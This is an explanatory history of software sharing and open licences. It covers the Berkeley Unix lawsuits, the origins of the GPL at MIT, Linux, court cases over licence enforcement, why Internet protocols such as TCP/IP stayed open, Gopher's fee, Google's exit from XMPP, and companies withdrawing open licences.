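The release also had reasons beyond the norm among programmers. The judge who later heard the case listed the university's motives, including that it benefited from being the centre of Unix development and that AT&T's fee shut out all but the largest users. He named Bostic, Karels and McKusick as founders of a company that sold the system, and presumed that they had seen a chance to make money.

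### The lawsuits

That company, Berkeley Software Design, Inc. (BSDI), began selling a version of Net2 in January 1992, completed with replacements for the missing files, for $995 including source code. It advertised a 99 percent discount on the price of System V and gave its phone number as 1-800-ITS-UNIX. AT&T had by then moved Unix into a subsidiary, Unix System Laboratories (USL), which objected to the phone number and sued BSDI in April. BSDI replied that, apart from six files, it was only using what the university gave to everybody. In July USL added the university to the suit.

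Wagner (1992) reported in *USL Lawsuit Targets UC At Berkeley, BSDI* that programmers feared the case could stifle the exchange of ideas behind Unix and make cheap or free versions impossible. USL's legal argument gave them some grounds for this fear. Thousands of programmers had learned their trade from AT&T's code, and one of USL's witnesses, Mitzi Bond, suggested that students who had seen it were mentally contaminated, so that AT&T would have a claim on software they wrote afterwards.

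USL asked the court to stop BSDI from distributing its system until the trial. In March 1993 federal judge Dickinson Debevoise refused. His opinion, *Unix System Laboratories, Inc. v. Berkeley Software Design, Inc* (1993), described several weaknesses in USL's position.

The most serious problem was a missing copyright notice. Until March 1989, an owner who published a work in the United States without a notice could lose the copyright. AT&T had sent thousands of licensees the source code of 32V, the 1978 version of Unix that Berkeley had built on, without a notice. The omission would not have affected the copyright if AT&T had left the notice off only a few copies, or had registered the work within five years and tried to add the notice to the copies already sent out. AT&T did not register 32V until 1992.

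USL argued that it had never really published 32V, because it had supplied the code only to selected universities, government agencies and carefully screened companies. But the screening mostly established whether a customer could pay and would look after the code, and Debevoise pointed out that anyone who leases out property wants to know the same things. He concluded that USL had not shown that it could probably defend its copyright.

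The trade-secret claim was harder to decide. USL had hired a professor, John Carson, who spent more than 400 hours looking for traces of 32V in Net2. Excluding comments and files of shared definitions, the overlap was 56 of the kernel's roughly 230,000 lines and 130 of the remaining 1.3 million. Carson also found many matching names for files and functions. Debevoise held that the names were not secrets because anyone could print them from binaries AT&T had distributed without restrictions. The experts disagreed about whether the few copied instructions were already public. Debevoise wrote that "it seems that the side who gets in the last word wins," since each new statement rebutted the one before.

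Debevoise allowed that the way the pieces of Unix fitted together might still be a secret even if every piece had appeared in some textbook, and that downloading a whole system saves a programmer an enormous amount of work compared with assembling it from books. But the 1985 agreement let Berkeley distribute its own work freely once it had removed AT&T's code, and AT&T had not complained about earlier releases. Debevoise could not tell whether any secrets remained, so he decided only that USL had not shown it would probably win, which was enough to deny the injunction. Tech Monitor called the decision a surprise setback for USL, and BSDI, which said it had hundreds of orders, prepared to ship its product.

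AT&T had put a great deal of Berkeley's code into System V, which it was free to do if it gave credit. The University of California (1993) sued USL in turn, in a California court, because the latest release lacked the university's copyright notice. According to the Regents' brief, about half of that release came from Berkeley, a figure taken from a textbook by three AT&T employees. By comparison, the material USL was suing over probably made up less than one percent of Net2. The university wanted USL to reprint its manuals, notify every licensee and admit the oversight in full-page advertisements in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune*.

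USL's case against the university shrank again in September, when Debevoise dismissed the contract and trade-secret claims in *Unix System Laboratories v. Berkeley Software* (1993). The first ruling had dismissed none of the claims, though McKusick remembers it as having thrown out most of them. Debevoise didn't decide whether the contract and trade-secret claims were sound. He dismissed them because the university was an agency of the State of California, and the Constitution limits suits against states in federal court. The copyright claim survived for anything the university had done after November 1990, including the release of Net2. A private company in Berkeley's place would have had to fight all of these claims.

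Novell, a maker of networking software, bought USL from AT&T that year. Novell's chief executive, Ray Noorda, said publicly that he would rather compete in the marketplace than in court, and pushed for a settlement. The two sides reached one in January 1994 and announced it in early February. McKusick reports that the university removed three of Net2's 18,000 files, made small changes to others, and added USL's copyright notice to about 70, which stayed freely redistributable. The court papers give a total of 8,000 to 10,000 files, but three is a tiny share of either. In return, USL agreed to put the university's notice on certain files and credit its work, according to the press release reposted by Demetriou (1994) in *UCB/USL lawsuit settled*.

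The settlement stayed sealed for years, until someone obtained it under California's public records law. *The 1994 BSD Unix Settlement published* notes that neither side conceded the other's claims. No court ever gave a final ruling on who owned the disputed code. USL promised not to sue anyone who built on the next release, 4.4BSD-Lite. BSDI, NetBSD and FreeBSD all had to start again from that code and add their own improvements back in, which delayed them.

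Berkeley published 4.4BSD-Lite in June 1994 and shut down its research group a year later, leaving development to outside groups. People could now use, change and pass on a Unix-like system without paying AT&T or its successors. They could also put it into closed products, as AT&T and Sun had been doing with Berkeley's code for years.

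## How did free licences rebuild sharing?

Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a licence that kept companies from building closed products out of shared code, which Berkeley's licence allowed. He had worked since 1971 at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, where programmers routinely shared code, and he wrote the licence after that sharing broke down.

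### The break-up of the MIT laboratory

The laboratory's staff had written their own operating system. Anyone who saw a colleague using an unfamiliar program could ask for the source code and then read it, change it or reuse parts of it, as Stallman recalls in *The GNU Project*. People at other universities and companies could have the programs too.

In the 1970s some of the programmers built the Lisp machine, a computer designed to run programs written in Lisp, the main language of AI research. They wanted to sell it but disagreed about how. Richard Greenblatt planned a company without outside investors. As Stallman understood it, Greenblatt meant to hire the programmers part time so they could keep working at the laboratory. Most of the others doubted that Greenblatt could run a business and joined Russell Noftsker, a former employee of the laboratory, in founding Symbolics, which raised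 outside money and hired people full time. Greenblatt went ahead with his own company, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI).

Symbolics and LMI both licensed the Lisp machine's software from MIT. They had to let MIT use their improvements, but the contract did not entitle MIT to add them to its own version, which both companies used. For a while the companies' programmers contributed their improvements to MIT's version anyway. Symbolics stopped doing this in early 1982, according to *Trouble in Paradise*. MIT could still run Symbolics' version, but LMI could not. Stallman sided with LMI and spent two years writing his own equivalents of Symbolics' new features.

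In *My Lisp Experiences and the Development of GNU Emacs*, Stallman (2002) blames Symbolics for destroying the laboratory's community by hiring "all the hackers" except himself and a few who worked part time for LMI. He was making much the same complaint soon after the events, since *The Road to GNU* (1983) has a section headed "The Lab Betrayed".

Dan Weinreb, a co-founder of Symbolics, calls Stallman's account "highly biased" and in places "just plain wrong". In his *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, he counts only four full-time employees and one part-timer from the laboratory. He argues that the same people would have left even if there had been only one company, and points out that LMI also kept its own improvements proprietary. He also says that Symbolics caught Stallman looking at its code. Stallman replies that he was entitled to read it at MIT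 and did so at first, but later worked only from the release notes. Newquist reports in *The Brain Makers* that Symbolics staff watched Stallman's screen over the network and complained to MIT that he was passing their code to LMI.

Weinreb counted from a list of the company's founders, so he may have left out people who joined later. A thesis he otherwise praises puts the number at fourteen. But even five people could have been most of the group that kept the laboratory's software running. Stallman also mentions a cause unrelated to Symbolics. Digital discontinued the computer for which the laboratory had written its operating system, which made nearly all of that system's programs obsolete.

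The two men agree on the facts that matter most for the history of sharing. Key programmers left, and both companies then treated their improvements as property. The programmers did not need to change their minds about sharing, because they now worked for competing firms and the contract with MIT did not require those firms to keep sharing. A norm held by a small group can fail quickly when an employer hires its members away, because those who remain may be too few to do the work and have no claim on what their former colleagues write.

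### From the Emacs "commune" to the GPL

By 1981, Stallman was already distributing Emacs, a text editor that users could extend with their own commands, on condition that they send him every improvement. He called this the "EMACS commune". Kelty points out that the terms were not quite legally binding. People followed them because they respected Stallman and wanted each other's extensions.

James Gosling, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote a version of Emacs for Unix. He gave it away for years and accepted corrections from users. In April 1983 he announced that the company Unipress would sell it, because he could no longer keep up with maintaining the program and mailing out tapes. Stallman called this "software sabotage". Fen Labalme, who had contributed code, felt that Gosling had violated the contributors' trust, but Gosling had never promised them in writing that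 the program would stay free.

On 27 September 1983 Stallman announced that he would write a complete Unix-compatible system and give it away. He named it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". In January 1984 he resigned from MIT so that it could not claim his work and turn it into a proprietary product, although the laboratory let him keep using its facilities. He sold tapes of his new GNU Emacs for $150 each. In 1985 he set up a charity, the Free Software Foundation, which took over the tape business and hired programmers.

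GNU Emacs soon had its own copyright problem. It contained some of Gosling's code, which Stallman believed he could use because Gosling had given Labalme permission to distribute it. Labalme could not find the permission, and Gosling said his records were in a shambles. Unipress warned that using the program was "not necessarily proper". Stallman still thought he could use the code, but in the summer of 1985 he rewrote the disputed parts in about a week so that nobody would be afraid to use GNU.

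Kelty argues that Stallman worked out his licence through this quarrel, rather than deriving it from a principle he already held. The dates support this account, since Stallman opposed signing any software licence in 1983 but began attaching copyright notices and written permissions to his own programs in 1985. By 1986 he was asking contributors to sign their copyright over to the Foundation, so that nobody could later accuse GNU of using their code without permission. At first, each program had its own version of the licence. In 1989 the Foundation published a single licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), followed by version 2 in 1991.

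The GPL also dropped the commune's central rule, that users had to send improvements back to Stallman. Instead, anyone who distributed the program had to offer the source to its recipients, so the arrangement could work among people who had never heard of him.

### How copyleft works

If Stallman had given up his copyright, any company could have made a closed version of his software. He thought permissive licences had the same weakness. MIT had released the X Window System, which draws windows on a screen, under a permissive licence. Computer makers adapted it and shipped it as a binary with their proprietary versions of Unix, so most X users had no right to share or change it. The developers of X had expected this and did not mind, because they wanted as many users as possible, but Stallman wanted every user to have the source.

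He used copyleft to get it. Suppose that a television maker wants to use BusyBox, a collection of small Unix tools under version 2 of the GPL:

1. The authors of BusyBox own the copyright, so the company needs their permission to copy, change or distribute it. The GPL gives everyone that permission, with conditions.
2. The company adapts BusyBox to its televisions. As long as it keeps the adapted version to itself, it does not have to show anyone the source.
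3. The company sells televisions that contain the adapted binary. It must now supply the complete source, including its own changes, or enclose a written offer to supply it. The offer must be open to anybody and last at least three years.
4. Whoever receives the source gets it under the GPL. A rival manufacturer may use the changes in its own televisions on the same terms, and the first company may not add restrictions.
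5. If the company refuses to supply the source, it loses its permission. It is then infringing copyright with each television it sells, and the authors can ask a court to stop it.

The conditions also cover code that the company combines with BusyBox into one program, but not separate programs stored on the same television.

Authors who use the GPL give up most of their power to stop copying and changes, but keep enough to stop anyone who tries to close the program. Without copyright they could not demand the source, because a company could copy and change the program without their permission. Stallman says that copyleft uses copyright law but "flips it over".

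If the Lisp machine's software had been under the GPL, a copyleft licence, Symbolics could still have hired the same programmers. But it would have had to offer its customers the source of its improved version, and any customer could have passed that source to LMI. MIT owned the software, though, and could have sold Symbolics a separate licence without these conditions.

### Do courts enforce open licences?

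In 2007, BusyBox's developers filed the first American lawsuit over the GPL, against Monsoon, whose devices contained the program. The case ended with an agreement to publish the source, according to FOSS Force (2025), but a settlement does not bind other courts.

An appeals court addressed the legal question a year later, in a dispute over model train software. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for setting up the chips that control the trains. The project used the Artistic License, an open licence with looser conditions than the GPL. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program that contained some of DecoderPro's files, without the authors' names, copyright notices and description of changes that the licence required.

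The trial court thought the licence was so broad that Katzer had at most broken a contract. This was a serious threat to open licences because authors who charge nothing have trouble proving that a breach cost them money. Both sides in the case admitted that there might be no way to calculate damages under contract law. Such authors need a court order to stop the violation, which was easier to get for copyright infringement.

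In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit reversed the trial court on this point. The licence let people copy and change the files "provided that" they did certain things. The judges read these terms as conditions of the permission, not as separate promises, so anyone who ignores them has no permission and infringes copyright. Katzer had argued that Jacobsen had no economic interest to protect because he gave the program away. The judges disagreed, since an author can gain a reputation, users and free improvements that way. They sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Jacobsen should get his order. The ruling established that such terms can be conditions under copyright law, and the GPL also grants its permissions with the words "provided that".

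### Linux

By 1991 GNU had most of the parts of an operating system but no finished kernel. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki who had been using Minix, wrote one and put it on the Internet. He first forbade anyone to charge for copies, then moved Linux to the GPL in 1992. People combined it with GNU's programs to make a complete free system. Berkeley's system was in some ways more mature, but an AT&T subsidiary was suing over it at the time.

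Torvalds developed Linux in public from early on. Programmers emailed him changes, and he accepted the ones he liked. As the work grew, he relied on maintainers who each looked after one part of the kernel and passed approved changes up to him. Nobody needed his permission to work on Linux, and the GPL allowed anyone who disliked his decisions to fork it.

Companies now pay for most of this work. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, identified 227 employers behind the changes in version 6.19 of the Linux kernel. Intel made 11.1 percent of the changes, Google 7.7 percent and Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, 5.8 percent. Developers known to be working without an employer made 3.9 percent, and LWN could not identify the employer, if any, behind another 9.8 percent. That leaves about 86 percent from people doing paid work. LWN's *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, on the version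 that Torvalds released in April 2026, gives similar figures, with Intel at 10.8 percent and developers without an employer at 4.2 percent. These figures are only a rough guide to who does the work, because a one-line correction counts as much as a large new feature.

Chip designers such as Intel, AMD and Qualcomm made at least 30 percent of the changes in Linux 6.19. Like IBM in the 1950s, they sell a complement of software, a product that sells better when software is cheap or free. They would struggle to sell a chip that Linux does not support to anyone who runs Linux.

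The GPL makes this spending safer, because a competitor that ships an improved kernel must offer its customers the source. But it is probably not the main reason for the spending, since companies also pay for work on FreeBSD, whose permissive licence would let them keep their changes private. Under either licence, a company that keeps changes private has to adapt them again whenever the shared version changes, which gives it a reason to contribute them. The GPL better explains why nobody sells a closed version of Linux, the way Sun and AT&T sold closed versions of Berkeley's code.

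Linux also differs from GNU in who owns it. Torvalds does not ask contributors to sign over their copyright, so each contributor, or more often their employer, owns the code they wrote. To relicense the whole kernel, someone would have to get permission from thousands of owners, some of them dead or out of business, and replace the code of any who refused or could not be found. The kernel has more than 43 million lines, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). No rule forbids relicensing, but the number of owners and the amount of code make it practically impossible.

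No company can close the next version of Linux as Oracle did with Solaris, even by hiring Torvalds and all his maintainers, because the new version would have to build on code that belongs to too many other people. This protects users from a change in terms much better than a single owner's promise could, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep funding new versions.

### What the GPL does not reach

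The GPL requires a company to share a program's source only if it gives people a copy of the program. In 1991 customers could hardly use a program without having a copy. Now a company can run a modified program on its own servers and let customers use it over the Internet. The customers receive web pages or data but not the program, so the company may keep its changes secret. A search engine or an online shop, for example, can run a modified version of Linux without publishing its changes.

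The Affero licence is an attempt to close this gap. A company called Affero introduced the first version in 2002, and the Free Software Foundation published its own in 2007. The 2007 version is nearly the same as version 3 of the GPL, except that anyone who modifies the program and lets people use it over a network must offer those users the modified source. A company that runs the program unmodified has no such duty, and the licence does not cover the separate software that the company uses to manage its servers. Some companies avoid the risk altogether. Google, for example, forbids its staff to use code under this licence.

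A manufacturer can also publish its source and still stop people from using changed versions on the device they bought. Vizio's televisions run Linux and BusyBox, but they accept only software that carries the company's cryptographic keys, as heise online's *TV Software* explains. An owner can therefore read and edit the published code but cannot install the edited version. The owner also cannot easily check that the television runs the published code.

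The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and sued the company in 2021, alleging that it had not supplied proper source code. In December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal ruled on one part of the dispute in the Orange County Superior Court's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). She held that version 2 of the GPL requires Vizio to supply source code that people can change and use in other programs. It does not require the company to let them put changed versions back on the television and keep the television working. The Conservancy says the ruling is narrower than some reports suggested, and that Vizio still owes buyers the scripts that installed the original software. The licence gives that argument some support, because its definition of source code includes the scripts "used to control compilation and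 installation".

Version 3 of the GPL, published in 2007, explicitly requires manufacturers to supply installation information (Today's General Counsel, *What the Vizio Ruling Means for Open Source and General Public License*, 2026). Linux is still under version 2. Torvalds did not want the new requirement, and even if he had, the change would have been extremely difficult because the kernel's copyright is split among many owners. This split ownership also keeps Linux from adopting the Affero licence. It protects the kernel from being closed, but it makes gaps in the licence very hard to fix.

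Enforcement depends heavily on who is allowed to sue. According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all the earlier American suits over version 2. Many copyright holders are companies or volunteers with little wish to spend years in court. The Conservancy is suing Vizio as a customer, arguing that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit people who receive the software. FOSS Force reported in December 2025 that Leal had tentatively agreed that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. In February 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, she ruled that a trial, then set for August, would have to decide whether buyers can enforce the licence. If they can, a manufacturer that ignores the GPL could face a claim from any of its customers.

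## Why did the Internet's protocols stay open?

The Internet's protocols have stayed open for more than forty years without a copyleft licence. Any company may build them into a closed product, and many do.

A protocol is a precise description of how two computers communicate, including how one marks the start of a message and what the other sends back. Kelty distinguishes it from an implementation, which is a program that follows the protocol, and from a standard, which establishes the protocol people should use for a given purpose. A protocol is open if anyone may read the description and write an implementation without paying or asking permission. An implementation of an open protocol can still be closed. For example, a company can sell a web server with secret source code, and it will work with every browser as long as it follows the published rules.

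A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it. *n* users make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. Most people never contact most others, so the protocol's value probably grows more slowly than that. But a newcomer still has good reason to join the largest network, so a protocol that gets ahead early is hard to displace.

### Public money and working code

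In 1969, researchers working for the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began connecting computers in a network called the ARPANET. They circulated proposals in numbered memos, each titled "Request for Comments" (RFC). Vint Cerf, one of the network's designers, later compared the early ones to letters in a public debate. As discussion moved to email, the RFCs increasingly recorded conclusions. The researchers usually wrote software to try out a proposal, argued about the results, and settled on a standard once the software worked. Anyone on the network could have an RFC delivered automatically by email. No RFC was ever classified, although the Defense Department was paying for the work during the Cold War.

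Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design behind TCP/IP in 1974. They wanted to link the ARPANET to a radio network without changing how either worked internally. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each computer an address and carries data between networks in small packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets back in order and resends any that go missing. Cerf and Kahn had no product to protect, so they could publish everything.

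DARPA also paid for implementations, including the one in Berkeley's version of Unix. The contractor Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) gave Berkeley a prototype that took up a computer's entire processor and was still slow. Bill Joy rewrote it to run at least ten times faster, then refused BBN's finished version. The two versions competed for years. Some sites ran one and some the other, which did little harm because both followed the same protocol.

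IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* reports that DARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol on 1 January 1983, so its contractors had to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected. DARPA paid for the network and ordered the switch, which had little to do with the researchers' norm of sharing.

Kelty cites an estimate that 98 percent of American computer-science departments added TCP/IP to their Unix systems. He took the figure from a history that took it from a textbook, so it is safest to read it as "nearly all". He thinks the timing was lucky. Before 1983, university researchers had good reason to install the protocols because they wanted to reach the largest network in the world. A few years later, Unix had become a commercial business, and manufacturers might have ignored TCP/IP or produced incompatible versions.

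The same manufacturers' handling of Unix itself gives this some support. By the mid-1980s more than 100 versions were in use. Everyone said they wanted a standard, but the companies could not agree on one. In October 1987 AT&T and Sun announced that they would merge their versions. This alarmed IBM, Digital and others, who formed the Open Software Foundation to promote a different standard. AT&T, Sun and seventeen other companies responded by forming Unix International. About ten companies belonged to both groups.

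The comparison with Unix is limited, because a manufacturer could profit from adding unusual features to a Unix computer that was still useful by itself, while a computer with an unusual version of TCP/IP could not exchange data with the others. Manufacturers were therefore more likely to sell customers a different network, as several already did, than to split TCP/IP into many versions.

### Why openness did not save OSI

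IBM introduced its Systems Network Architecture in 1974, and Digital followed with DECnet. Each company designed its system mainly to connect the computers it made. That suited customers who bought everything from one supplier and gave them a reason to keep doing so. General Motors had dozens of factories and hundreds of suppliers, whose computers mostly could not communicate with one another.

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) was the official effort to write open networking standards. In 1977 representatives of the British computer industry proposed that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write standards that would let any maker's computers work together. They hoped to open up a market that IBM and the national telephone monopolies expected to dominate. Delegates from ten countries met in early 1978. They divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom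 to applications such as email at the top, so that separate committees could work on them.

By the mid-1980s nearly everyone expected OSI to win. European governments, IBM and Digital all backed it. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from its own TCP/IP to OSI, and in 1988 the Commerce Department required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. Textbooks called OSI inevitable, but few working implementations existed.

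The OSI committees were slow. Every standard had to pass through four stages of approval, and delegates argued over details such as whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". Computer scientists wanted each packet to travel separately, while telephone engineers wanted to set up a fixed path first, as for a phone call. The committees included both, which made OSI bigger and harder to implement. A member of the American delegation recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully exploited the other delegates' quarrels. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, a supporter of OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

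IEEE Spectrum concludes that OSI failed because it was open, since its rules let every interested party take part, including those who wanted to delay it. This is convincing if openness means who could participate. In the years that mattered most for its design, TCP/IP was much less open to outsiders than OSI was. Cerf had tried to get an international standard adopted, but gave up in 1975 after a committee of telephone engineers rejected his group's proposal. He and Kahn then developed TCP/IP among a small community of DARPA contractors, where no competitor had a vote.

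But OSI was less open than TCP/IP to people who wanted to use the finished standards. ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time, and anyone who bought them still had to write the software. TCP/IP's documents were free, and so was working source code that programmers could copy and improve, because American taxpayers had already paid for the work. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, said his customers had to choose between something free that they just had to load and something more complete but expensive.

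Kelty also credits the World Wide Web, which ran on TCP/IP and gave companies a strong reason to install it. But the web came rather late to have caused TCP/IP's lead, since OSI was already in serious trouble when Carpenter gave his talk, two years before the web's public release. The web probably made that lead permanent.

### Gopher and the web in 1993

Two systems for finding documents over TCP/IP competed in the early 1990s, and in the spring of 1993 their owners made opposite decisions about whether to charge for them. Programmers at the University of Minnesota released Gopher in April 1991. It presented the Internet as a series of menus that people with little knowledge of computers could use. Tim Berners-Lee, a programmer at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, released the World Wide Web the same year. It put links inside the documents. At first Gopher was far more popular.

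Early in 1993 the University of Minnesota said that companies would have to pay to use its Gopher server software. The fee would be hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on the business, according to MinnPost's *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol* (2016). Universities and other non-commercial users would still pay nothing. Many users had contributed code and felt betrayed. The Gopher team replied in March that the university was cutting budgets and could not justify more spending on Gopher unless it got something in return. The team never had more than six people, and they also had to answer the university's computer help line.

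John Franks, a mathematician at Northwestern University, reacted immediately. He wrote in *FYI*, a message to a Gopher discussion group on 11 March, that there was "a good chance that greed has killed gopher" (Franks 1993). He had hoped that scholarly journals would use Gopher, but he did not think they could afford 7.5 percent of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. He called the fee a golden opportunity for the web's developers.

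On 30 April 1993, CERN put the web's basic browser, basic server and shared library of code in the public domain. CircleID's *Celebrating 30 years since the World Wide Web was released* recounts that CERN gave up all intellectual property rights to the software, in both source and binary form. Its stated aim was to encourage compatibility and common standards. CERN Courier's *CERN's ultimate act of openness* (2019) traces the decision to the laboratory's 1953 founding agreement, which requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Money probably mattered too, because CERN's member states paid it to do physics and it did not need to earn anything from the web.

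The usage figures that Lee, in *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, collected show how quickly the two systems changed places:

| Date | Web | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | 0.002% of traffic on the Internet's main US network, 127th-largest source | |
| June 1993 | 0.25%, 21st | |
| September 1993 | 16th | 10th |
| Whole of 1993 | traffic grew 341,634% | traffic grew 997% |
| April 1994 | | 6,958 known servers |

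CERN counted just over 500 web servers in late 1993. Web traffic passed Gopher's by the spring of 1994, according to Fortune (2016), and within months Gopher's began to fall. The web's growth rate looks enormous because the web started from almost nothing. Traffic figures also overstate the web's use, since one page with several pictures counts as several transfers.

Berners-Lee was sure the fee was to blame. In a memoir passage quoted in FOLDOC's *gopher* (2001), he called it "an act of treason" against the academic and Internet communities, and said that industry dropped Gopher because using it had become too risky. He had an obvious interest in this explanation, but Franks had predicted much the same thing before anyone knew the outcome.

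Part of the damage came from confusion between the protocol and one implementation of it. The licence text from the University of Minnesota (1993) covered the university's own software, and the team had published the Gopher protocol as an RFC in March. Anyone could write another Gopher server and give it away, and some people did. The leader of the Gopher team was still explaining this in September, when he told a journalist that the university did not intend to charge companies for running servers that other people had written (McCahill, 1993, *article in september 20th issue of INFOWORLD*). But a company choosing between Gopher and the web could avoid the question of fees by using the web.

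Gopher would probably have lost to the web even without the fee. Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, displayed pictures alongside text and was much easier to use than the Gopher programs. In 1994, faster modems made the wait for those pictures bearable. Gopher also had poor search tools, and its small team kept control of development instead of letting outsiders do more of it. The fee cannot explain why Mosaic's developers chose the web, because they released their first version in the winter, before the quarrel over fees became public.

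Gopher was well ahead of the web when the University of Minnesota announced a fee for it. *The U's Gopher system was the early way around the Net*, a newspaper article based partly on interviews with Gopher's creators, reports that the web had already taken over by the time the university began charging. That may be true if charging means collecting money rather than announcing the fee.

Gopher's traffic also grew elevenfold in 1993, but universities ran many of the servers and did not have to pay the fee, so the total doesn't show how companies responded to it. Lee points out that Gopher programs soon acquired many of Mosaic's features and that Mosaic could display Gopher menus. But by 1994, Gopher lacked people who wanted to build on it. The fee probably drove some developers away and hastened a defeat that was already likely, though we can't tell by how much from only two systems that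 differed in so many ways.

CERN stopped paying for the web. In 1994 it committed to building the Large Hadron Collider, and Berners-Lee left to found the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) at MIT. Before handing over the software, CERN changed its mind about putting it in the public domain. François Flückiger, who had taken over the web team, worried that somebody could appropriate code that had no owner. CERN explains that he therefore released the next version of the server, in November 1994, under a permissive licence that let the laboratory keep the copyright and required others to credit it.

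### After privatisation

Until 1992, the managers of the government-funded backbone, which carried traffic between other networks, banned commercial traffic. The government retired the backbone in 1995, and private companies took over the job. These companies had shareholders and competitors, and could have tried to replace the public protocols with their own.

No company could close TCP/IP. The protocols' specifications were public, Berkeley's code was available under a permissive licence, and no company owned the protocols the way AT&T owned Unix. A company could add private features to its own implementation, but any change that stopped its customers from reaching everyone else would make its service less valuable. In 1995 even a large Internet provider served only a small part of the network. Providers therefore had a commercial reason to follow the shared rules, even without a licence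 requiring it.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which began meeting in 1986, took on most of the work of maintaining the protocols, and it publishes its standards as RFCs. People take part as individuals, without having to represent a company or a government. They can be very protective of the protocols. In 1992, when several leaders suggested borrowing some protocols from OSI to relieve a shortage of Internet addresses, hundreds of engineers protested and removed those leaders.

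Patents threatened open protocols more than copyright did, because even a program written from scratch to follow a published protocol could infringe a patent. A company could help write a standard, wait until everyone depended on it, and then demand royalties.

The IETF deals with patents mainly through disclosure. Participants must reveal any patents that they know they or their employers hold on what they propose. The holder may still charge for a licence, but the engineers can choose another method while the design is easy to change. The W3C has a stricter rule. In 2001 it considered allowing "reasonable" royalties on patents in web standards, and many developers objected. The policy it adopted in 2004 requires companies that work on a standard to license their essential patents without charge, apart from any they formally exclude early in the process. Neither organisation can bind a patent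 holder that takes no part in its work.

These rules turned part of the openness norm into something closer to a contract. They seem to reflect what engineers learned from experience. *Protocol Success*, a 2008 RFC by Thaler and Aboba, lists freely available code and freedom from restrictions on use among the factors that help a protocol succeed, along with good technical design and the possibility of gradual adoption.

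Companies sometimes tried to change standards to suit themselves. Netscape and Microsoft both added private extensions to HTML, the language of web pages, as they competed over browsers in the 1990s, and some pages then worked properly in only one browser. But the web already had so many users and authors that neither company could realistically abandon the shared core of HTML.

### Google leaves the open chat network

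A company can stop using an open protocol at any time. XMPP is an open protocol for instant messaging. As with email, people can have accounts with different companies, or run their own servers, and still exchange messages, an arrangement engineers call federation. Google used XMPP for its chat service, Google Talk, and was one of the protocol's best-known supporters.

In May 2013 Google announced Hangouts as a replacement for Google Talk. It told developers that Hangouts "does not support XMPP", in a note quoted in *Google Talk discontinued*. The digital-rights group EFF criticised the move from open to proprietary protocols as a step backward for users, and Google then confirmed that it was reducing its support for XMPP, according to Practical Technology's *Google moves away from the XMPP open-messaging standard*.

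Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013) reported that some XMPP connections still worked after the change, but that contacts on servers outside Google had disappeared. The network had been open because users could reach those contacts. If Google customers can use a different chat program but can only reach other Google customers, the company still controls whom they can talk to.

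A network becomes more valuable as more people join it, which helped keep TCP/IP open, but the same effect can encourage a company to close its network when it has most of the users. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people use one chat service and the other ten run their own servers. If the large service disconnects, each of its customers loses ten possible contacts, but each outsider loses 90. The outsiders have a strong reason to join the large service, and its customers have little reason to leave. If a hundred small services each had one user, any service that disconnected would cut its user off from the other 99.

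This reasoning fits Google, which was far larger than the private servers it cut off, but it does not prove Google's motive. Google also faced competitors that ran closed chat networks. Gmail, however, still exchanges messages with other email providers. A mail service would quickly lose customers if they could not use it to reach their employers and banks.

Google broke no licence when it disconnected from other XMPP servers. XMPP's published standards remained free to use, and people who ran their own servers could keep running the same software. But Google owned the accounts and servers on its side, and neither the IETF nor anyone else could require it to stay connected.

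## Why do companies withdraw open licences, and what happens next?

A company that controls the copyright in an open-source program can release the next version under a more restrictive licence, just as Google was free to leave the open chat network. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source to more restrictive licences since 2018.

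### How one company gets control

A young company often publishes its program under an open licence to attract the users it needs. When outsiders offer improvements, the company asks them to sign a contributor agreement. Some agreements transfer the copyright to the company, while others leave it with the contributor but let the company distribute the work on any terms. Drew DeVault, a programmer quoted by InfoQ (2021), pointed out that the search program Elasticsearch had 1,573 contributors who still owned their code. They had all given the company Elastic this permission, so their ownership did not stop it from changing the licence.

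A company that owns the copyright in a program can license it on any terms, while outsiders have only the rights in the public licence. Bryan Cantrill, a former Sun engineer, warned in *Corporate Open Source Anti-patterns* (2012) that assigning copyright to a company creates a "permanent asymmetry". Companies first made money from this asymmetry by releasing programs to the public under the GPL and selling a different licence to customers who disliked its copyleft conditions. In a talk reported in *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026), Richard Fontana, an IBM lawyer speaking for himself, called this practice the first example of a recurring pattern.

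Companies usually withdraw an open licence after a cloud provider such as Amazon starts running the program on its own servers and charging customers to use it. Most open licences allow this. The company that wrote the program often sells the same service, and its investors see a much larger firm taking customers with software it got for free. Foster cites Dirk Riehle's argument that a company needs the goodwill of open source less once its product has matured, while its investors still want a return. So the company releases the next version under a licence that restricts competitors.

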